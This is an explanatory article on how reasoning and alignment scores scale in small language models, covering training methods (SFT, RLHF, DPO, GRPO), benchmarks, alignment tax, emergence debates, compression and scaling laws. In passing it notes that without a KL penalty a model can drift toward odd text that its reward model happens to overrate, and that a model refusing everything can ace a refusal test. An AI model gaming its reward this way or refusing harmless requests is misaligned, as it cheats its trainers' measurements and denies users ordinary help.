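# How alignment and reasoning performance scale in small language models

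## What are small language models, and how are they scored?

A small language model has roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Like any language model, it is a program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A model's size is its number of parameters. The largest open models have a trillion or more and need a data centre, while a small one can run on a laptop or a phone. Researchers value small models mostly because they are cheap to train, so a university group can train the same model dozens of times and change one thing each time.

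For that reason, much of what researchers know about alignment training and reasoning came first from small models. Alignment training tries to make a model behave as people want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, defined an aligned model as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Reasoning, in this literature, means reaching a correct answer that takes several steps, usually in mathematics or science. Researchers want to know how both change as models grow, and how much general ability a model loses in alignment training. They are less sure how well findings from small models apply to models a hundred times larger.

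### Sizes and families

There is no agreed maximum size for a "small" language model. The limit is about 4 billion parameters in *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026), 7 billion in *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) and about 20 billion in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) uses the term for models of 1 to 30 million parameters. What counts as small has also changed over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest was called GPT-2-XL (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

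Two papers can report quite different sizes for the same small model, depending on whether they count its embedding table. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in this table, which has one row of numbers per token. Askell and colleagues left the table out of their parameter counts, which run from 13 million to 52 billion. Their smallest model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and works out to 512 numbers per row, so the table alone holds about 34 million numbers, more than twice the reported 13 million. In their 52-billion-parameter model, the table adds about 1 percent.

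The gap is wider in current releases. Google DeepMind lists its Gemma 4 E2B at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5.1 billion with embeddings, because every layer has its own lookup table. The next size up, E4B, has 4.5 billion effective parameters and 8 billion with embeddings. Other models use a mixture of experts: they hold many blocks of parameters and run only a few of them for any one token. Gemma 4 26B A4B holds 25.2 billion parameters and activates 3.8 billion, so it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion model but still needs memory for all 25 billion. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on December 4, 2026, is also a mixture of experts. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local deployment. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and is the first small-to-medium model of the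 Qwen4 generation, according to the Chinese news report *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (凤凰网, 2026). Neither model is small by total count. Size is easier to compare between dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Several open model families allow such comparisons. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, suits the purpose best because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo with its training data and intermediate versions, and OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 covers the low end of the range with sizes of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion, and its SmolLM3 has 3 billion.

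The other families come from companies that also build products on them. Meta's Llama 3.2 has text models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 has an 8-billion model. Recent reasoning papers use Alibaba's Qwen family most. *How Small is Enough?* (2025), a study of automatic program repair, compares six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion. The Qwen3.5 generation has dense models of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026), and Qwen recommends the 2-billion model for prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning and research. Google's Gemma 3 came in sizes of 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026). Gemma 4 adds dense models of 12 and 31 billion to the sizes above.

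Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Developers often train the smaller ones by distillation, on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, as Meta did with the two small Llama 3.2 models. A gap in scores between the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models therefore reflects the use of a teacher as well as the number of parameters.

### How training proceeds

Training begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

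$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one given 0.1 adds 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss, and the result is a base model. It continues text fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages do.

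Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training with the same loss, usually computed only on the answer tokens. This teaches the model the format of a conversation and much of the tone.

SFT has examples of what to do and none of what to avoid. Preference training supplies the contrast. People see two answers to the same prompt $x$ and mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Its loss is

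$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the better answer gets the clearly higher number. The language model then practises: it writes answers, the reward model grades them, and training raises the probability of answers with high grades. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

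In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage (normally the SFT model), $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers generated by $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model can start producing odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, and lose some of its ordinary language ability.

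*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead writes the objective with the reward alone. Its main experiments use a simpler procedure called rejection sampling, which draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the kept answers, and repeats. Preferences don't always come from people either. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), which covers models of 70 to 410 million parameters, creates the worse answer in each pair by cutting a good text off mid-clause, shuffling its sentences or attaching the continuation of a different text. A reward model trained on such pairs can tell whole text from broken text, but that falls short of judging whether an answer is helpful.

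Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which the new model's probability for an answer equals the old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, up to a constant for each prompt. Turned around, this expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, plus that constant. Put into the reward model's loss, the constant cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is

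$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with every symbol as before. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the better answer more likely, relative to its starting point, than the worse one. Only the difference counts, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely. DPO needs no sampling during training, which makes it popular with groups that have few processors.

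The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, replaces the reward model with a program. The model writes out its working on a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and the reward is 1 or 0. A common version samples a group of answers to each problem and trains the model to make those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, which is a concern for weak models on hard questions. Many current small models were trained with some combination of these stages. Users can switch the written-out reasoning of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 on or off.

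### What the scores measure

Researchers score these models on reasoning, alignment and retained ability, which is what a model can still do after alignment training. The table lists the usual tests. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | What one item asks | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (reasoning) | Which of four endings best continues a short everyday scene? | 25% |
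| ARC (reasoning) | A school science question, nearly always with four options; the set has an Easy and a Challenge part | about 25% |
| GSM8K (reasoning) | A school word problem of several steps; the model must produce the number | near 0 |
| MATH (reasoning) | A competition problem; the model must produce the exact answer | near 0 |
| Choice of the better answer (alignment) | Which of two replies to a user is more helpful, honest or harmless? | 50% |
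| Win rate (alignment) | A judge compares replies from two models to one prompt | 50% means a tie |
| TruthfulQA, single-answer form (alignment) | A question that invites a popular error; one option is true | a little over 20% |
| Refusal and jailbreak tests (alignment) | A harmful request, stated plainly or in disguise | none |
| LAMBADA (retained ability) | The missing last word of a passage, hard to guess without the whole passage | near 0 |
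| MMLU (retained ability) | An exam question from one of 57 subjects, with four options | 25% |

Chance level matters more for small models than for large ones because small models often score close to it. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E2B scores 43.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 37.5 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Guessing would score about 25 percent on GPQA Diamond, so the model is about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score. Guessing would score almost zero on the AIME, so the model's lower score there is further above chance. Google DeepMind's results for Gemma 4 don't include HellaSwag, ARC, GSM8K or MATH, which are now used mainly in research on smaller or older models.

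In many multiple-choice tests, the researcher computes how probable the model finds each option, instead of asking it to choose one, and counts the item as correct if the right option is the most probable. Long answers are less probable than short ones simply because they have more tokens, so Askell and colleagues divided the probability of each answer given the question by its probability without the question. This made a significant difference on their own test of better and worse replies. That test had only about fifty comparisons per category, so a category score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

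Their test also shows a general problem with alignment scores. The models did best in the honesty category, although they plainly made things up in conversation. The researchers attributed this to the honesty items partly measuring knowledge. A larger model can therefore score higher on an alignment test because it knows more, without any change in how it tends to behave.

Win rates do not require a fixed correct answer, but they depend on the judge, which may be a paid contractor or another language model. Researchers sometimes convert them into Elo scores, as in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 percent of comparisons. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal test, so careful evaluators add harmless requests that sound dangerous and count refusals of those as errors. A very small model can also look safe because it cannot write usable instructions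 for anything.

### Perplexity, alignment tax and scaling laws

The most sensitive measure of retained ability is held-out loss, the next-token loss on text unseen in training. Papers often report it as perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a loss of $L$ nats per token. If a model's held-out loss rises from 2.30 nats per token before alignment training to 2.40 after it, its perplexity rises from $e^{2.30} \approx 10.0$ to $e^{2.40} \approx 11.0$. Loosely, its uncertainty has grown from that of an even choice among ten tokens to that of an even choice among eleven. A rise of 0.10 nats increases perplexity by about 10.5 percent from any starting loss. Blind guessing over the 65,536-token vocabulary used by Askell and colleagues would give a loss of 11.1. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and splits text differently, so losses from the two can be compared in bits per character but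 not per token.

The alignment tax is the drop between the two measurements, which is 0.10 nats in this invented case. If the same model also falls from 45 to 43 percent on HellaSwag and rises from 38 to 39 percent on ARC, it has an alignment tax of 2 points on HellaSwag and an alignment bonus of 1 point on ARC. The 2-point drop is about 4 percent of the model's original HellaSwag score, but 10 percent of the 20 points it scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

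The measured loss from alignment depends on which model is the baseline. Lin and colleagues compare the model after RLHF with the model after SFT, so their results leave out any ability lost during SFT. They also use several scales (accuracy for common-sense questions, word overlap for reading comprehension, and a translation score for French to English), so a point lost on one is not equivalent to a point lost on another. Askell and colleagues mostly did no training, and instead compared test scores with and without a long prompt of example conversations placed before the test. On LAMBADA, they found that formatting details changed the score far more than the prompt did, which is a reason to distrust a small loss in any study that also changed the format. Whether small models appear to lose more than large ones depends on these differences in measurement.

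A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models and their training data grow. The usual form, with the letters changed from those in Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers fit $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to a set of finished training runs. The exponents set the pace: if $a$ is 0.3, ten times the parameters halves the second term, and the next halving takes another tenfold increase. The third term stays where it is until the data grow too. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget the formula also gives the best split between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in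 2022 got conflicting answers about that split, and how far small models can be trusted for such fits is still in dispute. The formula predicts loss only; a benchmark score needs a further step from loss to accuracy.

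## How do reasoning scores change with size?

Within a model family, reasoning scores rise with size, though each doubling of the parameters usually adds fewer points than the one before. Training affects scores about as much as size does. The score gap between two models of nearly equal size from successive generations can be larger than the gap between two models of the same generation that differ tenfold in size.

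### Points gained per doubling

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) compares 101 models on problems that a program generates. Each of its 44 kinds of task has more than $10^{15}$ possible problems, so a model has almost certainly never seen the same one in training. The easy suite covers arithmetic, counting and simple statistics, the medium suite covers number sequences, and the hard suite covers puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The overall score is the average of the three suite scores. The table shows the percentages for the dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, where B means billions of parameters.

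| Qwen3 model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.24 | 19.88 | 14.51 | 28.21 |
| 1.7B | 70.58 | 42.28 | 24.38 | 45.75 |
| 4B | 82.15 | 59.47 | 34.28 | 58.63 |
| 8B | 82.35 | 60.24 | 36.78 | 59.79 |
| 14B | 86.78 | 69.54 | 42.51 | 66.28 |
| 32B | 84.38 | 76.42 | 43.42 | 68.07 |

Reasoning scores rise more per doubling in size below 1.7 billion parameters than above it. The gain per doubling between sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ is the difference in score divided by $\log_2(N_2/N_1)$. From 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters (1.5 doublings), the overall score rises 17.5 points, or about 11.7 per doubling. From 1.7 to 32 billion (4.2 doublings), it rises 22.3 points, or about 5.3 per doubling. The gains are uneven, with rises of only 1.2 points from 4 to 8 billion and 1.8 from 14 to 32 billion, both within the variation between repeated runs.

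Some slowing is unavoidable, because a score cannot pass 100 percent. At 11.7 points per doubling, Qwen3 would reach 100 at about 42 billion parameters. Models also tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are mostly hard. But the 100 percent limit doesn't seem to explain all of the slowing. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) have no upper limit, and their growth slowed too, from 66 percent per doubling up to 1.7 billion parameters to 24 percent per doubling after that. From 14B to 32B, the score on the hard suite rose by less than a point, even though more than half of its problems were still unsolved.

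Away from both ends of the scale, scores can rise almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters trained with the same recipe. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that their average score on a set of multiple-choice, reading, mathematics and coding tests rises from 27.4 to 56.5, or about 8.8 points per doubling in size. A log-linear fit to the four smaller models predicts the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. However, the larger models were also trained on more text, from 423 billion pretraining tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so the trend reflects the combined effect of size and data.

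### Why scores can seem to jump

Small models' scores may also stay at chance across several sizes and then rise quickly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it, a definition recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Multi-step reasoning was a prominent example, and for some years many researchers thought it needed about 100 billion parameters.

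One reason reasoning scores can jump with size is that a single wrong step can spoil an answer. Suppose a problem takes 10 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then reaches the right answer with probability $p^{10}$. A model at 50 percent per step solves 0.1 percent of the problems, one at 80 percent solves 11 percent, and one at 95 percent solves 60 percent. On a four-option test, a model that goes wrong can still guess, so the three models would score about 25, 33 and 70 percent. The improvement from 80 to 95 percent per step is half as large as the one from 50 to 80, but it raises the test score by about 37 points rather than 8.

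A pass mark also makes steady improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that rises evenly with the logarithm of model size, on a test that counts only results above a fixed threshold. The test result changes from fail to pass at a single size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that most reported jumps come from measures like these. They rescored results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they said some real jumps could exist. They also expected larger test sets to smooth the curves. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems.

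Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They ordered models by pretraining loss instead of size, and replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model assigned to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities and equals 0.75 for an even guess among four options. Both improved markedly only once the loss fell below a threshold, just as accuracy did. This is good evidence that some jumps still appear when the measure changes. It doesn't rule out the compounding in the worked example, though, because the probability of a final answer can still depend on the model getting several things right at once.

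*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the way Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. Their index divides the total rise in score by the median step from one model to the next. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an index of 85/10, or 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises a practical objection, that a measure has to reflect whether the model has mastered the task. Partial credit for a nearly correct sum makes the curve smoother even though the model still got the sum wrong.

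*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, but these include word length and vocabulary, which have little to do with reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi results in BeyondBench are more relevant, although the abrupt change there comes with puzzle difficulty rather than model size. The puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five disks and 63 with six. If a model made each move correctly 99 percent of the time, its success rate would fall from 73 to 53 percent. Most open models instead did well with up to five disks and failed completely with six or more, so their accuracy per move probably fell too.

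Some apparent jumps come from comparing different kinds of models. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* reports a "transition" between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on four-option questions about network management, where Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored 37.3 percent and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 53.1 percent. But IBM's Granite model with 1 billion parameters scored 55.9 percent, so the jump is between model families. The smallest model in the study, with 135 million parameters, scored 22.4 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing, possibly because unreadable answers were counted as wrong.

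Researchers who compare small base models now often avoid right-or-wrong scores. *The COUNT* (2026), for example, uses the probability a model assigns to the reference answer as its main test measure, because accuracy is noisier across model sizes and training budgets.

### Equal size, different training

In *ThinkSLM*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested the belief that reasoning needs a very large model. They ran 72 models from six families on 17 benchmarks, three times each. They counted models of up to about 30 billion parameters as small and included compressed versions of larger ones. An earlier version with 14 benchmarks, *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), gives the detailed scores.

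Small models often ignore the requested format, so the team first had to decide how to mark their answers. On 100 GSM8K problems, people judged 43 of SmolLM2-1.7B's answers correct, GPT-4 Turbo marked 42 correct, and a widely used automatic scoring program counted 18. The team therefore used GPT-4 models as judges for most tests. Some of the low scores that other studies report for small models may be due to the format of the answers.

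Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8 percent on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B scored 54.8. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen's 18 trillion tokens of training text and its more thorough post-training, and conclude that these matter more than the number of parameters. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each, and GSM8K problems may have been in the training data. Memorization can't explain the whole gap, though, because Qwen2.5-7B also outscored a Mistral model of the same size, 36.1 to 14.1, on the newly generated problems of BeyondBench.

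Size mattered more on some tests than on others. Between the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models, accuracy at sorting lists of numbers rose from 57.7 to 87.2 percent, while GSM8K scores rose only from 91.8 to 95.4 because the 7B model was already near the maximum.

Successive generations of one family make a closer comparison. On BeyondBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 19.6 percent and Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.8. That 26-point gain is larger than the 22 points Qwen3 gained from 1.7B to 32B. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 59.8. The newer models also write far more before they answer, with an average of 5,703 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 787 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the gain therefore comes from training models to write out long reasoning.

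Scores can rise without an increase in model size, even within a generation. On *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test that builds questions out of knowledge statements, the first Qwen3-4B scored 23.6 percent. A later reasoning version of the 4B model scored 33.5 percent, higher than Qwen3-14B at 30.8 percent. Pretraining has improved as well. *No Second Run* (2026) compares base models on 13 benchmarks, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averages 76.7 and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 66.2, although both activate about 3 billion parameters per token.

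Newer models do not always score higher on reasoning. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67.1 percent on 1,085 short structured tasks and the much newer Qwen3.5-2B scored 65.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Plain text prediction has also changed less than reasoning. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models compress recent text, with lower scores being better. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 7.15 and Qwen3.5 scored 6.98. Within Qwen3.5, going from 2 to 4 billion parameters improved the score from 7.75 to 6.98, more than four times the gain from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5.

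All of these comparisons change several aspects of training at once. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) varied only the text. They trained models of 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens filtered to match what American schools teach up to fifth grade. Each model had a control with the same architecture, number of tokens and recipe, but unfiltered text. With the filtered text, larger models did better on mathematics within the curriculum and slightly better on problems just beyond it. On more advanced problems, size did very little to make up for the material missing from the text.

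Current releases show how far training can offset size. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, activates 2.8 billion of its 15 billion parameters per token. It scores 11 on a combined index of many tests, ahead of Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B at 6, according to Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on the model. 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026) reported in September that OpenBMB's smaller MiniCPM5-2B averaged 53.9 on 34 benchmarks that its developers chose, more than Qwen3.5-4B. The article also gives the 2B model 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The index's scale has evidently changed since then, because in December the highest score for any open model under 4 billion active parameters was 11.

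### Compressed models

Developers can also shrink a model after training. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning sets a share of the parameters to zero. Srivastava and colleagues found that quantization lowered scores much less than pruning did. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-14B scored 94.7 percent on GSM8K, about the same as at full precision, but its sorting accuracy fell from 74.6 to 69.6 percent. The 4-bit model needed about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. The uncompressed 7B model needed 30 gigabytes and scored lower on both tests.

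Pruning cut the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B from 83.5 to 51.9 and its sorting accuracy from 60.1 to 15.9. Even the 51.9 may overstate the pruned model's ability, because developers usually retrain pruned models to recover lost performance, most often on GSM8K itself. On other tests, pruned models frequently wrote nonsense.

Quantization is riskier for the smallest models. In *BPDQ* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.0 percent on GSM8K at 16 bits, between 30 and 36 percent with three 4-bit methods, and below 20 percent with 3-bit methods. Its HellaSwag score fell by less than 2 points at 4 bits. Compounding errors may explain the difference. On a 10-step problem, a drop in accuracy per step from 91.5 to 88.7 percent is enough to lower the final score from 41 to 30 percent. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes 8-bit quantization as nearly lossless and 4-bit as damaging on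 complex tasks.

### Transfer to unfamiliar problems

A high score on familiar kinds of problem may not carry over to others. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (October 2026) tested this with coloured-grid puzzles in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, using more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the model must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is unrelated to the school-science test called ARC. For training, the researchers used programs that each produce endless variants of one puzzle.

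The three fine-tuned models each have a different architecture. Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only model, which processes the puzzle and its answer as one sequence of tokens. T5Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, is an encoder-decoder, which processes the whole puzzle in both directions before generating the answer. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture of experts with 14.3 billion parameters, of which 2.7 billion are active. The table gives the percentage of grids each model got exactly right.

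| Condition | Decoder-only | Mixture of experts | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants of the training puzzles | 54.4 | 32.8 | 21.1 |
| Original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 |
| Small grids in training and test | 68.5 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Small grids in training, large in test | 24.3 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Large grids in training and test | 65.0 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Large grids in training, small in test | 51.4 | 36.4 | 45.0 |

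All three models lost at least nine-tenths of their score on the original puzzles, partly because those puzzles are harder and partly because they are unfamiliar. Changing the grid size is a cleaner test because the transformations stay the same. Models trained on small grids lost between 40 and 59 points on large ones. Models trained on large grids transferred much better to small ones, and the encoder-decoder even scored higher on small grids than on large ones.

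The three models differ in training data, capacity and maximum input length as well as architecture, so their scores are not a ranking of the architectures. Their order also depends on the form of the answer. When the models wrote a short program for the transformation instead of the grid, the mixture-of-experts model came first with 59.0 percent and the decoder-only model second with 52.3 percent.

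Nishat and colleagues used only one size of each architecture, so their study doesn't show whether larger models transfer better. The earlier benchmark by Srivastava and colleagues suggests that they do, at least for small changes to the problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.4 points lower on altered GSM8K problems than on the originals, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 12.7 points lower. The two models were 11 points apart on GSM8K but 44.6 points apart on MR-GSM8K, which tests the intermediate steps of the reasoning (11.0 for the 3B model and 55.6 for the 32B model).

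## What does reasoning training add to a small model?

Reasoning training usually raises a small model's scores in mathematics. The gain is smaller than for large models and depends on what the model could do beforehand. Some of it comes from learning how to lay out an answer. The smallest models can lose accuracy when they are trained on a strong teacher model's long solutions.

### How GRPO works

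The usual method of reinforcement learning on checkable answers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do on each problem. GRPO saves memory by dropping this network and comparing several answers to the same problem instead.

A right answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In a group of $G$ answers to one problem, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

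$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be 2.65, so a right answer has a stronger effect when it is rarer.

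GRPO also limits how far one group can move the model. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, the token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

to the training objective, minus a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a right answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20 percent.

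A model that never succeeds gets no signal, because every advantage in an all-wrong group is 0. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that all $G$ independent tries in a group fail is $(1-p)^G$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives this chance as 18.5 percent when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.3 percent when $p$ is 0.3. When $p$ is 0.01, it is 85 percent. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) notes that a group with only correct answers also gives no signal, but in that case the model has less left to learn.

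All-wrong groups are associated with worse results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems for which the model produced no right answer and relative test performance. One remedy, used in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), is to make problems easier by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution to finish, with a longer beginning for harder problems. *Gradient Starvation* proposes giving every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1, without subtracting the mean. Training on an all-wrong group then makes those wrong answers less likely, but the group still contains no right answer for the model to learn from.

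### How the gain changes with size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They used base and instruction-tuned versions and ran each configuration three times. Their "test loss" $L$ is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong, which is different from next-token loss. It follows

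$$\log L(N,X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $X$ is either the training compute or the number of training problems. $E(N)$ sets the starting level for each size, and $k(N)$ sets how fast failures fall as training continues. $K_{\max}$ is the highest value $k$ can approach, and $N_0$ is the size at which $k$ reaches half of it.

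A fit to the early part of training, with compute as the variable, gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion for base models, and $K_{\max} = 0.128$ and $N_0 = 17.3$ billion for instruction-tuned models. Using the amount of data instead of compute changed these values little.

Doubling the compute multiplies the failure rate by $2^{-k}$. The table applies the base-model values to each size and also lists the share of held-out problems that the base models solved after training.

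| Model size | $k$ | Fall in failures per doubling of compute | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| 1.5B | 0.014 | 1.0% | 11.6% |
| 3B | 0.025 | 1.7% | 18.2% |
| 7B | 0.047 | 3.2% | 33.8% |
| 14B | 0.070 | 4.7% | 45.0% |
| 32B | 0.096 | 6.4% | 54.0% |
| 72B | 0.114 | 7.6% | 60.7% |

The 7B model fails on 66.2 percent of the problems. If the trend continued, doubling its compute would lower that to 64.1 percent. Halving its failures would take about 2.5 million times the compute, compared with about 430 times for the 72B model.

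The formula makes small models look slightly worse at learning than they are. A model that goes from solving 1 percent of problems to 7 percent has seven times as many right answers, but its failures fall by only 6 percent. All-wrong groups are another likely reason for the low values of $k$, since small models fail on most of these problems.

To test the formula, Tan and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted $k$ for the 72B model. The constants from this fit give 0.122, close to the measured value of 0.114 in the table. The test is fairly easy, because 72 billion is little more than twice 32 billion. The formula also has no expression for $E(N)$, so it predicts how fast a larger model will improve but not what it will score.

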